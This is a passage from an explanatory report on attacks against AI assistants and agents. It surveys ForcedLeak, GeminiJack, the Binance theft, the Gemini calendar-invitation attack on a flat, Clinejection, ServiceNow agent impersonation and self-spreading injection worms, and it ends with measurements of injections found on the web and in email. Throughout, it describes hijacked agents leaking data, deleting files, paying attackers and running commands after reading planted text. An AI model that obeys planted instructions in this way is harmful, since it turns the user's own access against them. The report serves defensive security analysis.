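### ForcedLeak and GeminiJack

ForcedLeak, Noma Security's demonstration against Salesforce's Agentforce, used a much simpler way to get data out than EchoLeak, which relied on an approved service that would fetch other addresses. BeyondMachines reports that Noma's researchers paid $5 for an expired domain that was still on the approved list.

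The Hacker News (2025) reports that Noma blamed both the list of trusted addresses and the model's failure to separate data from instructions, but Salesforce's fixes addressed how data left the system. Salesforce regained control of the expired domain and stopped Agentforce from sending output to addresses not on its trusted list. A planted instruction might still steer the agent, but the attacker would need another way to get data out.

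GeminiJack, also a demonstration by Noma, gave the attacker more choice about what to steal. The attacker planted text instructing Google's Gemini Enterprise to run its own search, for example for emails from the sales department, and to put the results in an image address. A routine search by an employee was enough to trigger the attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* explains that a company chooses the assistant's data sources in advance and that they then remain available for every query. Text planted in a calendar invitation could therefore lead to a search of mail and documents unrelated to the meeting.

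Google responded by separating Gemini Enterprise from Vertex AI Search, a related search product. But Noma's Sasi Levi told SC Media that Google had not disclosed the technical details of its fix (*Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise*). Customers therefore have little basis for judging how many similar attacks the fix would stop.

Customers remained exposed while the suppliers fixed these flaws. Salesforce took six weeks from Noma's report to its main fix on 8 September 2025, according to the dates in ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*. Microsoft took about four months to fix EchoLeak, and Google took about five to fix GeminiJack. If criminals had found the same flaws during that time, most customers would have had no warning.

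### The Salesloft Drift thefts

Unlike these demonstrations, the thefts of August 2025 were crimes, and they affected far more companies. Drift is an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to customers. Salesloft, which makes software for sales teams, bought it in 2024. Many of these companies connected Drift to their Salesforce accounts, where they kept sales and support records, using a common type of access token called an OAuth token.

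The thieves started with Salesloft. The Record reports that they had access to its GitHub account from March to June 2025. They downloaded material, added a guest user and studied the systems behind Salesloft and Drift. They then got into Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took the tokens for customers' connections.

Between 8 and 18 August, the attackers used these tokens to export data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. They searched the stolen records for passwords, keys to Amazon's cloud and tokens for the data storage service Snowflake. Larsen, Lin and colleagues at Google (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, believe the attackers mainly wanted login details for further attacks. The attackers also used tokens from Drift's email connection to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Larsen and colleagues found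 no flaw in Salesforce's core platform.

Cloudflare (2025), which provides security and other services for websites, published an unusually detailed account of the theft of its data. On the evening of 12 August, the thieves used the credential for the Drift connection to log in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account and listed the kinds of record it held. Over the next two days they examined how Cloudflare organised its support cases, retrieved some customer data, counted accounts and users, and checked how many requests the system would allow. On 16 August they counted the support cases, and the next day they exported the text in just over three minutes. They then deleted the export job to hide what they had done, but Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from other logs.

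Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled Drift's tokens on 20 August. Cloudflare did not learn it was a victim until 23 August, six days after the export. It then searched the stolen text for secrets and found 104 tokens for its own services, which customers could have pasted into support requests. Cloudflare replaced them all and found no sign that anyone had misused them.

The exact number of victims is uncertain. Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, according to Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration*, and Cloudflare wrote of hundreds of victims. The Hacker News (2025) reported that only 22 companies had confirmed by early September that the thefts affected them. Some of the 700 may have lost nothing, and others may have preferred not to say. Those that came forward included security companies such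 as Zscaler and Palo Alto Networks.

The thieves found Drift customers' tokens in Drift's own cloud environment. Salesloft said the campaign did not result from a weakness in Drift, SecurityWeek reports, and this is true in the sense that nobody attacked the chatbot. But the distinction makes little difference to customers who had trusted Drift with access to their data. CyberScoop noted at the time that Salesloft had not explained how the thieves got in or why it kept the tokens there.

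### Where the known losses came from

The Drift thieves used stolen tokens to send ordinary database queries to Salesforce. They did not use prompt injection, and the AI itself played no part. This is the only one of these cases with known victims, so the evidence so far suggests that a company has more reason to fear the theft of an AI product's tokens than prompt injection by email.

A stolen token is more reliable than planted text, and it gives the attacker access to every record it covers. A successful EchoLeak attack would have exposed only the data in one employee's context, whereas the Drift thieves got tokens for hundreds of companies by breaking into one supplier.

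The two kinds of theft are not equally easy to discover, which weakens this comparison. Cloudflare could time the thieves' queries to the second. After an attack like EchoLeak, a company might find only an employee's normal question and a request to an approved Microsoft service. Researchers found the flaws in Copilot, Agentforce and Gemini because they were looking for them, and criminals who found similar ones would not announce it. Some thefts by planted text may have gone unnoticed, although one on the scale of Drift would probably not have stayed hidden for long. The hundreds of Drift victims also came from a single break-in, so they show how far such a theft can spread but not how often one happens.

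The Drift case is relevant to AI platforms even though the model played no part in it. Companies had given the chatbot standing access to their data to make it useful, and every new connector creates another credential to steal. Cloudflare used Drift to let visitors to its website get in touch, but anyone with the credential for that connection could read the text of its support cases. Cloudflare now advises companies to give each outside application only the access it needs, and to watch for unusually large exports.

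An intruder with this kind of access might still find an AI assistant useful. The thieves took nearly five days to get from their first login at Cloudflare to the main export, and spent much of the active time learning how the company organised its data. An assistant could answer many questions about that in plain language. An ordinary export would still be faster for copying every support case, but an assistant would be better at finding one acquisition plan among thousands of documents.

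### Old permissions and new search

Suppose someone at the building company saved a list of salaries years ago in a folder that all staff could open. That person has since left, and nobody else remembers the file. The permission was always wrong, but it did little harm because employees could only find the file by chance. Now the company connects an assistant to its shared folders, and a clerk asks it what site managers earn. The assistant finds the list, confirms that the clerk has permission to open it, and answers.

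Every access check in this case worked correctly. In practice, the file was protected by being hard to find, and the assistant made it easy to find. Company search engines already did this to some extent, but they usually needed the right keywords and returned a list of documents to read. An assistant can work from a vague question and combine what it finds in several files.

This also makes a stolen account more useful to an attacker, because even a junior clerk's account can often open far more data than the clerk has ever seen. Varonis makes a similar point about SearchLeak, in which the attacker would have had all of the victim's access, and gives salary details and acquisition plans as examples of what might leak.

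Planted text makes excessive permissions even more dangerous. Brodt and colleagues point out that one poisoned document can affect every user whose AI retrieves it. If 50 employees ask questions that bring up the document, the attacker needs only one of them to have access to something valuable. Correcting only senior managers' permissions would therefore leave the organisation heavily exposed through its other employees.

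Confidential information also turns up in places nobody thought to restrict. Some Cloudflare customers put passwords or tokens in their support requests, although Cloudflare never asked for them. A company that reviewed its folders by name would probably class support cases as routine correspondence, but an assistant that reads the text could find the passwords in them.

Labels can keep sensitive files out of an assistant's answers, but only if someone has applied them, and a forgotten salary list from years ago probably has no label. Before connecting an assistant to all its data, the building company could have a few trusted employees with ordinary clerks' permissions ask it about salaries, passwords and planned redundancies. Any answer they should not have received means that a file's permissions need correcting.

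## What happens when attackers trigger actions through the AI

An attacker who steals data usually still has to use or sell it. If the AI can also act, the attacker may get what they want immediately, because the AI sends the message, changes the record or makes the payment.

This is the confused deputy problem again. An accounting system can check that the assistant's account is allowed to change a supplier's bank details, but it can't check who prompted the change. An attacker therefore doesn't need permissions in the accounting system if they can influence an AI that has them, which they can do by any of the four routes on the building company's map.

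The risk depends on what the AI is allowed to do. A message from the assistant comes from a real company address, so people tend to believe it. A payment costs the company money directly, and a changed record can misdirect every later payment that relies on it. An AI that can deploy software can put an attacker's program on the company's servers, where it may reach systems that no outsider could.

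One wrong action can do more damage than a leak because the company has less time to respond. Cloudflare had time to replace the access tokens it lost in the Drift thefts, but a company that pays a thief has already lost the money by the time it finds out. One action can also make others possible, as when an attacker creates an administrator account and then works from it. Still, a leaked takeover plan could easily cost a company more than a false invoice.

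### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.34 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. They had used one of Binance's internal AI tools to get closer to its wallets. AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026), a Reuters report whose headline gives the sum in Singapore dollars, says this could be the largest financial theft ever.

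Cryptocurrency moves when someone signs a transaction with a private key, which is a secret number. Binance keeps some of its cryptocurrency in "hot" wallets, which are connected to the internet, and uses an internal service to sign transfers from them. Once the cryptocurrency's network has confirmed a transfer, the sender cannot cancel it.

Binance published its first full account on 3 November. Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, follows Binance's description of three employees, whom it calls Engineers A, B and C. A and C worked on the wallet systems.

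The attack began in June, when Engineer A wanted to install a popular AI coding tool. A malicious search advertisement led the engineer to a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program that developers use to install other software on Macs. Binance noticed the infection, replaced the computer and changed the related credentials. By then the attackers knew what Engineer A did and who else was on the team.

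In September, someone posing as a project director contacted Engineer B through a genuine job-hunting platform. A supposed HR representative held the first interview and shared a social media account full of personal photos and videos to win the engineer's trust. Near the end of the second interview, the interviewers told Engineer B to download an "assignment" onto a work computer. The assignment's setup process ran malware that Binance's security software did not recognise. The malware replaced part of a legitimate development tool with a version that took commands from the attackers.

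On 20 October the attackers used Engineer B's computer to get into the internal AI tool, then used the tool to compromise the computers of Engineers A and C. On Engineer A's computer they found a token that let its holder deploy containers, which are packages that hold a program and everything it needs to run.

Nine days later, between 17:15 and 19:56, the attackers logged on to Engineer C's computer, used Engineer A's stolen credentials to deploy a container and started a malicious script. At 20:05 UTC, five hot wallets began sending 233.46 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP to an address the attackers controlled, and finished four minutes later. Other wallets sent about 970,500 SOL and 44.2 million OP, two more cryptocurrencies.

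Greig (2026), in *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft*, puts these first transfers at almost $400 million. An internal alert went off and Binance began to investigate, but the attackers then also took $1.4 billion in bitcoin. They used other mechanisms for 50 further transactions, which brought the total to $6.34 billion.

Although the alert worked, the attackers took most of the money after it. Binance suspended withdrawals, but this could not stop every unauthorised transfer. It also had to work out new procedures for revoking the attackers' authorisations during the theft. AsiaOne reports that the last unauthorised transfer was at 23:56, nearly four hours after the first.

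The thieves apparently did this without stealing a private key. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published on 30 October, reported that the company had found no evidence that any had leaked. The attackers' container could submit transactions to a signing service, much as the thieves at Bangladesh Bank sent properly authenticated Swift messages from the bank's own computers. The signing service was a confused deputy, and tricking it did not require AI.

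Other platforms helped Binance freeze about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total. Binance promised to cover customers' losses from its emergency fund and its own money. It says it has replaced 98% of the affected assets, but Onchain Diary's blog post *Binance Hack* rightly describes this as repairing the balance sheet, not recovering the stolen money. The thieves still had roughly $3.5 billion, which they moved to a new wallet every 25 seconds, according to the analysis company Elliptic. The FBI blames TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group, but North Korea denies any role.

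### What is still unknown about the AI tool

The detailed news accounts of Binance's report do not identify the AI tool or the model behind it. They also do not explain what the tool was for, which account it ran under, or how the attackers got from it to two other people's computers. The report lists "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' techniques. The Korea Herald's *Binance says fake job interviews, AI tool used in $6 bln theft* (2026) describes the tool as a springboard to the deployment token. At least four explanations fit these descriptions:

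- The tool let Engineer B act on colleagues' computers, and the attackers used it under Engineer B's name.
- The tool ran under its own account, which could reach computers that Engineer B could not.
- The attackers planted text in material that the tool later read for Engineers A and C.
- The attackers altered the tool or its settings, so that it delivered malware to the people who used it.

Only the third would clearly be prompt injection. Binance rebuilt both the tool and its access controls, which suggests that the permissions were part of the problem, but a careful company might rebuild both in any of these cases.

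According to Anadolu Ajansı's *Binance, uğradığı siber saldırıya dair ilk bulgularını açıkladı*, Binance is withholding some technical details so that other attackers cannot use them. Binance also calls the report an initial one and promises an independent review.

*Binance taps Google’s Mandiant, others for security audit after $6.3bn breach* (Bulusu, 2026) reported on 24 November that Binance had engaged three security companies, Mandiant, SlowMist and Verichains. None of them appears to have published findings by early December. Their findings may not establish what the AI tool did on 20 October, because the new reviews will check Binance's current security and assess its future readiness, according to iProUP's *Binance contrata a Mandiant, SlowMist y Verichains para otra revisión de seguridad* (2026). Greig reports that Binance had already hired a security company to check its account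 of the incident. That earlier review is more likely to show what the tool did.

### Was the victim's AI the new part?

In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues that the attack was new because of how the victim used AI, not how the attackers did. The poisoned installer, the fake recruiter and the reused credentials were all familiar methods that needed no AI model. Security specialists have asked for years what hackers could do with AI, but few have asked what they could do with the AI their victims already use. Segal calls the Binance hack the first large incident to bring that question into the public record.

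The timeline gives this reading some support. The attackers got into Engineer B's computer in September, but the deployment token was on a wallet team member's computer. They used the AI tool to get from one to the other. If this was possible because Binance had connected the tool to many engineers' machines to make it useful, then those connections created a path between teams that a list of each employee's permissions would not have shown. Many companies are now connecting AI tools to their engineers' work in the same way.

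The other reading is that this was an ordinary failure of access control. Attackers have long used remote management tools to move between computers, and an AI tool that inherits broad permissions is another such tool. The attackers could steal the money because a token on an engineer's computer let them put a new container near the wallets, and because the signing service accepted what the container sent. Both weaknesses would still have existed with a shared administration console in place of the AI tool. Segal's own list of familiar steps includes an overly broad deployment permission.

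The token may also have been left over from before June. Binance says it changed all related credentials after the first infection, so either the token was newer than that or the company missed it. Muncaster does not say which. The token evidently still worked on 29 October, nine days after the attackers reached the computer that held it. A token that expired sooner might have helped, although attackers who still controlled the computer could perhaps have waited for a new one.

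Some coverage overstates the AI's role. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, opens by saying that the hackers used the AI tool to take control of the wallets. The later paragraphs describe how they used the tool against two developers' systems, then used stolen credentials against the signing service nine days later. The headline of Landymore (2026), *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, attributes the hack to employees letting AI write their code. The June download did begin that way, but Binance caught it, and the malware that led to the theft came with a job interview.

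Access control explains the size of the loss better than the AI tool does, but the tool may explain how the attackers reached the wallet team at all. How new that was depends on the tool's permissions. If it only passed on rights that Engineer B already had, Segal's point is mostly that intruders have a new convenience. If it had wider rights of its own, it gave the attackers access that Engineer B's account could not.

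### Calendar invitations that operated a home

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) showed in *Invitation Is All You Need* that an outsider can trigger actions with text alone. They sent the owner of a flat in Tel Aviv a Google Calendar invitation with instructions hidden in its title. When the owner later asked Gemini, Google's AI assistant, about the coming week's events, Gemini read the invitation along with the others. Following the hidden instructions, it waited until the owner typed something ordinary, such as "thanks", and then used its connection to the flat's devices to switch off lights, open the shutters and turn on the boiler.

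The researchers didn't need a password or access to the devices, because the owner had given Gemini control of them and anyone who knew the owner's email address could send an invitation. The delay made the attack harder for the person in the room to understand, since they would have seen the shutters open after a polite remark.

Nassi and colleagues demonstrated 14 attack scenarios in all, including some in which Gemini deleted calendar events or started a video call. They rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high or critical, using their own scoring of likelihood and harm. They reported the attacks to Google in February 2025, and by the time they published in August, Google had added further checks, including requests for confirmation before some actions. Google said no criminal had used the method.

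If an attacker switches off the lights, they are easy to switch back on, but a boiler or an open window can cause irreversible harm, particularly if the owner is out. Companies that connect assistants to door locks, heating or machinery take on the same risk, which reviews of data access would probably miss.

### Coding assistants

Coding assistants can do more damage than most agents because developers let them run commands. They also run where the credentials for publishing software are kept, so an attack on one developer can reach that developer's customers. Three real attacks show how much the AI's role can vary.

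In July 2025 an outsider used an access token with excessive permissions to add a file to the source code of Amazon Q's extension for a popular code editor. Amazon then shipped the altered extension, which had nearly a million installations. The added text instructed the assistant to wipe the user's files and delete their resources in Amazon's cloud. Amazon said that a syntax error stopped the instructions from running and that no customer lost anything. The attacker told the news site 404 Media that the error was intentional and that the aim was to embarrass Amazon. A working version would have reached customers through the same official update.

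Attackers did cause harm when they tampered with Nx, a widely used tool for building software. In August 2025 they exploited a flaw in the project's automated checks, stole the token for publishing new versions and released infected ones, which remained available for about five hours. The infected versions contained QUIETVAULT, the credential-stealing program that Mandiant found looking for AI command-line tools. The program ran those tools with their permission prompts switched off. The security company GitGuardian counted 2,349 stolen secrets that the program had posted on public pages.

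Google's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* for the first half of 2026 describes an intruder who used a developer's GitHub token, stolen in the Nx attack, to gain administrator rights in the victim company's Amazon cloud within 72 hours. The intruder copied files and destroyed production systems there. The AI had at most helped with the first search. The later damage came from a chain of permissions that let a GitHub account create an administrator in the cloud.

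The 2026 attack on Cline, an open-source coding assistant, relied more on prompt injection. Cline's developers used an AI agent to sort the problem reports users posted on GitHub. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) showed that a report with a specially written title could make the agent run commands, and that an attacker could use this to obtain the tokens for publishing Cline. Khan, a security researcher, reported this on 1 January, got no useful answer and published it on 9 February. Cline then quickly removed the agent.

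It also tried to cancel the exposed tokens but deleted the wrong one. On 17 February someone used the token that still worked to publish a version of Cline that installed OpenClaw, another AI agent, on users' computers. Developers downloaded it about 4,000 times in eight hours. Khan believes that another person had found the test attack and used it against Cline before the fix. If so, a sentence in a public problem report led to the unauthorised release.

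OpenClaw is a legitimate program, so the users suffered little harm. They could remove it, and Cline could publish a clean version. An attacker with the same access could have installed malware such as QUIETVAULT instead. The leftover token also shows that removing a vulnerable agent does not end an attack if the agent has already exposed a credential.

### Impersonating users through ServiceNow's agents

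Many large companies run their IT help desks and staff services on ServiceNow. *BodySnatcher* (Costello, 2026), published in January by the security company AppOmni, describes how an outsider could have impersonated an employee and given orders to a company's ServiceNow AI agents.

Two weaknesses made this possible. ServiceNow had used the same secret for every customer to identify outside chat programs, so anyone who learned it could pose as such a program. The system then matched the program's user to an employee's account by email address alone, without a password or second factor. An attacker with the secret and an administrator's email address could therefore talk to the agents as that administrator. Costello had an agent create a new user with administrator rights, which would have preserved access even if ServiceNow had closed the original route.

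The agent received a clear request from what appeared to be an administrator and carried it out correctly. The attacker did not have to fool the model, and a filter for planted instructions would not have flagged the request.

The case helps in judging the dispute over Binance because the AI's contribution is known. An ordinary authentication flaw made the false identity possible. Before companies added agents, a visitor to the chat interface could mostly just follow scripted conversations, such as asking for a new laptop. The agents could create records almost anywhere in the system, so adding them turned a flaw with limited uses into one that could have given an outsider control of the whole platform.

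On 30 October 2025, a week after Costello reported the flaw, ServiceNow fixed it in the systems it hosts. The company knew of no attack that had used the flaw. Customers who ran their own copies had to install the fix themselves.

AppOmni had shown a different attack on ServiceNow's agents in November 2025, this one using prompt injection. A user with few permissions wrote instructions into a record. When a colleague with more permissions had an agent read the record, that agent called on a second, more powerful agent, which acted with the colleague's permissions. ServiceNow regarded this cooperation between agents as intended and clarified its documentation. A company could therefore be exposed even when there was no software flaw for the supplier to fix.

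### Instructions that spread themselves

Some planted instructions make an AI pass them on to other AIs, as the email worm Morris II did. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi describe the worm in *Here Comes The AI Worm* (2024). They tested it in their own environment, not on the public internet.

*AgentHopper* (Rehberger, 2025) applied the same idea to coding assistants. Text planted in a software project made the assistant download and run a program. The program looked for other projects on the developer's computer, added the text to them and uploaded the changes. If a colleague opened one of those projects with a vulnerable assistant, the text could spread to more projects. The attack relied on flaws in several assistants, and the suppliers fixed those flaws before publication.

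So far only researchers are known to have made injected text spread by itself. Criminals have used injected text in worms that spread by other means. In February 2026 the security company Socket described one that used stolen publishing credentials to spread between software packages. It installed a false connector on developers' machines. The connector contained hidden instructions for coding assistants to collect passwords and keys.

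Simple arithmetic suggests one reason for the absence of real outbreaks. The average number of new infections from each infected assistant is roughly

R = n × s × p,

where n is the number of people who receive its messages, s is the share of them whose assistant reads incoming mail and can send mail unattended, and p is the chance that the text works on such an assistant. The outbreak grows only if R is above 1. Suppose an assistant writes to 50 people, a tenth of them have a suitable assistant, and the text works one time in ten. R is then 0.5, and the outbreak soon dies out. At the 70% success rate that Ye and colleagues measured for their most effective framings, R would be 3.5.

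These inputs are invented, and real mail networks are less uniform. But the formula shows that the danger can grow without any new attack method, because s rises whenever companies let more assistants send messages without approval. Colleagues who share a supplier and its default settings would also probably have the same weakness.

### What the attacks needed and what the victims could undo

| Case | Did it need prompt injection? | Did it need a stolen account or credential? | What the victim could undo |
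|---|---|---|---|
| Binance | Unknown | Yes | Binance and others froze about 45% of the money |
| Gemini and the flat (demonstration) | Yes | No | The settings of the devices, but not any damage in the meantime |
| Amazon Q | Yes, inside an official update | Yes, to alter the extension | Nothing to undo, because the instructions failed |
| Nx | A ready-made prompt helped malware that was already running | Yes, to publish it | Victims could replace credentials, but not take back copied files |
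| Cline | Yes, by Khan's account, to get the publishing token | Yes, that token | Users could remove the unwanted program |
| ServiceNow impersonation (demonstration) | No | No, an email address and a shared secret were enough | An administrator could delete the new account, if someone noticed it |
| Morris II and AgentHopper (demonstrations) | Yes | No | Owners could clean infected files, but not recall messages |

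The most damaging attacks in the table, including the Drift thefts, used stolen credentials. Prompt injection alone was enough only in demonstrations, although the attack on Cline comes close, because the attacker appears to have used injected text to get the credential for the next step. An owner who defends against prompt injection and credential theft separately could miss that one can lead to the other. An agent that strangers can write to should not be able to reach a token for publishing software, even if its own task is minor.

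The method of attack has little effect on how much of the harm a victim can undo. Binance could recover only what other platforms froze in time, whether or not anyone had fooled a model. A company can restore deleted files if the attacker could not also reach the backups. Restoring changed records is less certain, because someone has to notice the change and know the old value. If the building company's assistant altered one supplier's account number, the company could correct it in a minute, but getting back a month of payments would depend on the thief's bank.

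## Judging how likely an attack is

To judge how likely an attack on its accounts assistant is next year, the building company's owner needs to keep demonstrations, attempts and confirmed losses apart, because each is evidence of something different. Researchers have turned many kinds of AI platform against their users, and the Binance thieves went through an internal AI tool to steal billions, but the owner can't work out the company's own risk from either fact.

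EchoLeak was a demonstration by researchers that an attack could work. The web page built to get a scam past an AI advertisement checker was an attempted attack by someone outside a laboratory. The Drift thefts were losses, but they did not involve prompt injection.

Researchers have published many demonstrations, but the number mostly reflects how many researchers are looking. *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) describes how Rehberger published a report a day in August 2025 on flaws in AI tools such as ChatGPT, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot. Some demonstrations also have high success rates. In a laboratory test that Gibney reports in *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, hidden text took over an email summariser every time. But that summariser had no safeguards, so the result is weak evidence about summarisers that have them.

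Attempts are better evidence of what attackers want, but many are pranks and most fail. Losses are the strongest evidence that a threat is real. They are also the slowest to appear, and a company may never notice that planted text caused one.

### Injections on the public web

Prompt injection attempts are easiest to count on the public web, because anyone can search it. Google searched for typical injection phrases in Common Crawl, a public archive that saves 2 to 3 billion pages a month. It then used its Gemini model to assess whether each passage was out of place on its page, and had people check the results. Most of the phrase matches were articles and research papers about prompt injection, so the search alone would have been misleading.

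Most of the genuine injections were pranks or attempts to add something to a summary, promote a business, or keep AI systems away. A few were malicious. Some of these instructed an AI to delete the user's files, and others instructed it to collect login details and email them to a given address, according to SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low*. The malicious injections were mostly crude, and Google saw little use of the better methods that researchers had published in 2025.

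Google repeated the scan on several versions of the archive and found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that rate it would triple in a year. However, Google published no counts, so the increase could be from 100 injections to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) reports counts of injections found online. The researchers processed about half of the archive for October 2025, or 1.2 billion web addresses, searching for 3,963 phrases and reviewing the matches, partly in groups. They found 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Two search engines for internet-connected machines supplied 3,312 more, for a total of 15,387. The researchers classified the injections by apparent aim, and some had more than one.

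| Apparent aim | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI, usually by making it write nonsense | 8,894 |
| Stop it from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Reveal that a visitor is an AI | 3,096 |
| Override its instructions for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, source or job candidate | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

In the Common Crawl part of the sample, the websites' own operators wrote about 81% of the injections. The typical author seems to be a site owner annoyed at programs that collect text for AI companies, rather than a criminal trying to reach a company's files. Nine of the 13 attempts at data theft targeted only the AI's standing instructions.

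Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether such text works. They took a random sample of 100 injections and gave the pages containing them to 13 models to summarise, with each page in four formats. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was 8% for small models that received the page as plain text, which removes the signs that a passage was hidden. For commercial models whose makers keep the weights private, it was 0.6% overall.

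Some of the low rates make the models look safer than they are. When the researchers supplied the raw page with all its code, about a quarter of the runs ended in an error, mainly because the page was too long for the model. In six runs, the model flagged the injection but still followed it. The test covered only summaries, so it does not show how often an agent with tools would have gone on to do something harmful.

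### Attempts to make agents pay

Security companies have looked for malicious cases more selectively. Unit 42 identified 22 techniques for hiding or wording injections in pages its systems detected. Of the injections it found, 28.6% were meant only to make the AI produce irrelevant output and 14.2% were meant to destroy data. Unit 42 gave no total, so these shares cannot show how common either kind is.

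Unit 42 described 12 websites or pages in detail. Four of them tried to make an agent spend money by buying a subscription, making a donation, ordering running shoes or sending $5,000 through PayPal. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* lists ten cases found by the security company Forcepoint, including a $5,000 PayPal transfer and a donation through the payment service Stripe. The PayPal instruction is from the same website that Unit 42 had described a month earlier, so adding the two lists together counts it twice.

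Sewani takes the exact payment amount and step-by-step directions as signs of a serious attack, but they could also be a prank, and neither Google nor Forcepoint reports that an agent paid. Sewani also takes wording shared by several sites as a sign of organised tooling. Khodayari and colleagues' results suggest that site operators may simply be copying each other, since 54 templates covered 95% of the injections they found and most of the writers were ordinary site operators. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* notes that neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

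The security company Zscaler has stronger evidence of criminal intent. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a fake software documentation page that Zscaler found. The page told coding agents they had to buy a $3 licence to fix an error, and explained how to pay the attacker in cryptocurrency. When Zscaler had its own agent visit the page with 26 different models, four made the payment.

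The attackers had also manipulated search engines to rank the page highly. Agents read the pages that a search engine puts first, not a random sample, so a single highly ranked page could reach many agents. The figure of one page in 124,000 is therefore an unreliable guide to how likely an agent is to encounter an attack.

### What the web scans miss

The building company's accounts assistant reads email, which outside researchers cannot scan. Email-filtering companies see a great deal of it but publish only fragments of what they find.

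Bertiger and Wescott, of the email security company Sublime Security, seldom see the kind of prompt injection that makes headlines. They put it at less than 1%, but don't say of what. Most of the hidden text they find is meant to fool AI spam filters. For example, one fraudulent email about cloud storage contained an Adidas newsletter in zero-size text, apparently so that a filter would classify the email as harmless marketing. Their colleagues Scholten and Filar (2026), in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, agree that almost all the injections Sublime has seen are attempts to get a harmless verdict from AI security tools.

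Wescott told IT Brew that he had seen "a few dozen" unique examples in one week and had not seen the tactic work. Microsoft detected 8.3 billion phishing emails in the first three months of 2026, according to the email company Paubox. The two numbers can't be used to calculate a ratio because Sublime sees only its own customers' mail, but they suggest that this activity is still small compared with ordinary phishing.

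The count also depends on how prompt injection is defined. A hidden newsletter contains no instruction, so strictly speaking it is not prompt injection, although Sublime calls it that. An email stating that the cement supplier has changed banks contains no instruction either. The published counts therefore include many texts that would not harm the accounts assistant and leave out emails like this one, which are one of the most likely ways to attack it.

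The web scans have other gaps. Google's scan did not cover most social media. Khodayari and colleagues could not detect text inside images or most injections in languages other than English, and a website can show an injection only to AI agents while giving the archive's crawler a clean page. They therefore describe their count as a lower bound. Attackers who hide from crawlers are probably more dangerous than those who don't, so the scans may disproportionately miss the most serious cases.

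### Attacks on AI in Google's threat reports

Google Threat Intelligence Group also publishes regular reports based on the attackers it tracks. As of February 2026, it had not observed state-backed hacking groups directly attacking leading models or generative AI products. By May, it was describing AI as a "high-value target".

The September edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes how a criminal group called UNC6780, or TeamPCP, tampered with software packages that many developers download. SecurityBrief Asia reports that the group used prompt injection to influence AI coding assistants and AI security scanners that examined the code. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*, the group also planted or altered files in the hidden folders that coding assistants use, and it stole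 login details for AI tools and sold them to other criminals.

Other criminals took models, prompts and source code from companies in several industries and threatened to publish them unless the owners paid. Some password-stealing programs now collect coding assistants' configuration files, which may contain access keys in plain text. SecurityBrief US also describes an intruder who switched on AI services in a victim's cloud account and requested more graphics processors to run unauthorised AI work.

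Only some of these incidents turn a company's AI against the company. Extortion over a stolen model is a familiar crime with a new kind of data, and the intruder in the cloud account wanted computing power. A stolen AI login threatens confidential data if the account is connected to the company's files, but otherwise it may just give the thief free use of a model. The injections aimed at coding assistants and scanners are the closest match. They show that criminals now use prompt injection in their attacks, though here it supported a method that already worked without it.

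Much of the September report and the main finding of the November one concern attackers' own use of AI, rather than their misuse of an organisation's platform. In September, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a group that used AI agents to plan, build and run a mass theft of login details in under six hours. Its November edition describes a move towards systems of several agents working together. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits with no human* (Markovic, 2026) reports that one such system exploited software flaws without human input. Suppliers had already issued patches for those flaws.

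These findings are a good reason to install patches faster, but they are not evidence that attackers are targeting AI platforms. A company that treated them as such would overestimate the threat to its assistant.

### Criminals who sell injection tools

In late July 2026, the email security company Proofpoint reported that criminals on closed forums were advertising tools for indirect prompt injection. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* gives prices from about $150 a month. The tools generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages that contain hidden instructions. Invitations are especially useful to attackers because some calendars add them before the recipient accepts.

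An advertisement shows that a seller expects buyers, but not that the product works. One PDF that Proofpoint examined had the instructions in a part of the file that an AI might never read. Proofpoint calls the methods experimental, and Underhill (2026) notes in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that Proofpoint had not established that they were widely used.

A subscription to the tools costs about $1,800 a year, so a buyer could profit from one modest success. Buyers also don't need to understand how models work. If the tools become reliable, the number of people able to attack an assistant could grow quickly, much as ready-made kits spread other kinds of phishing.

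### Two readings of the evidence

On one reading, attempts are rising and will keep rising as attacks become more profitable. The evidence for this is the 32% increase Google reported, the tools on sale and the injections by UNC6780. The economic argument is also plausible. Google expects more attacks because AI systems can now do more, which makes them more valuable targets, and because automation lowers attackers' costs.

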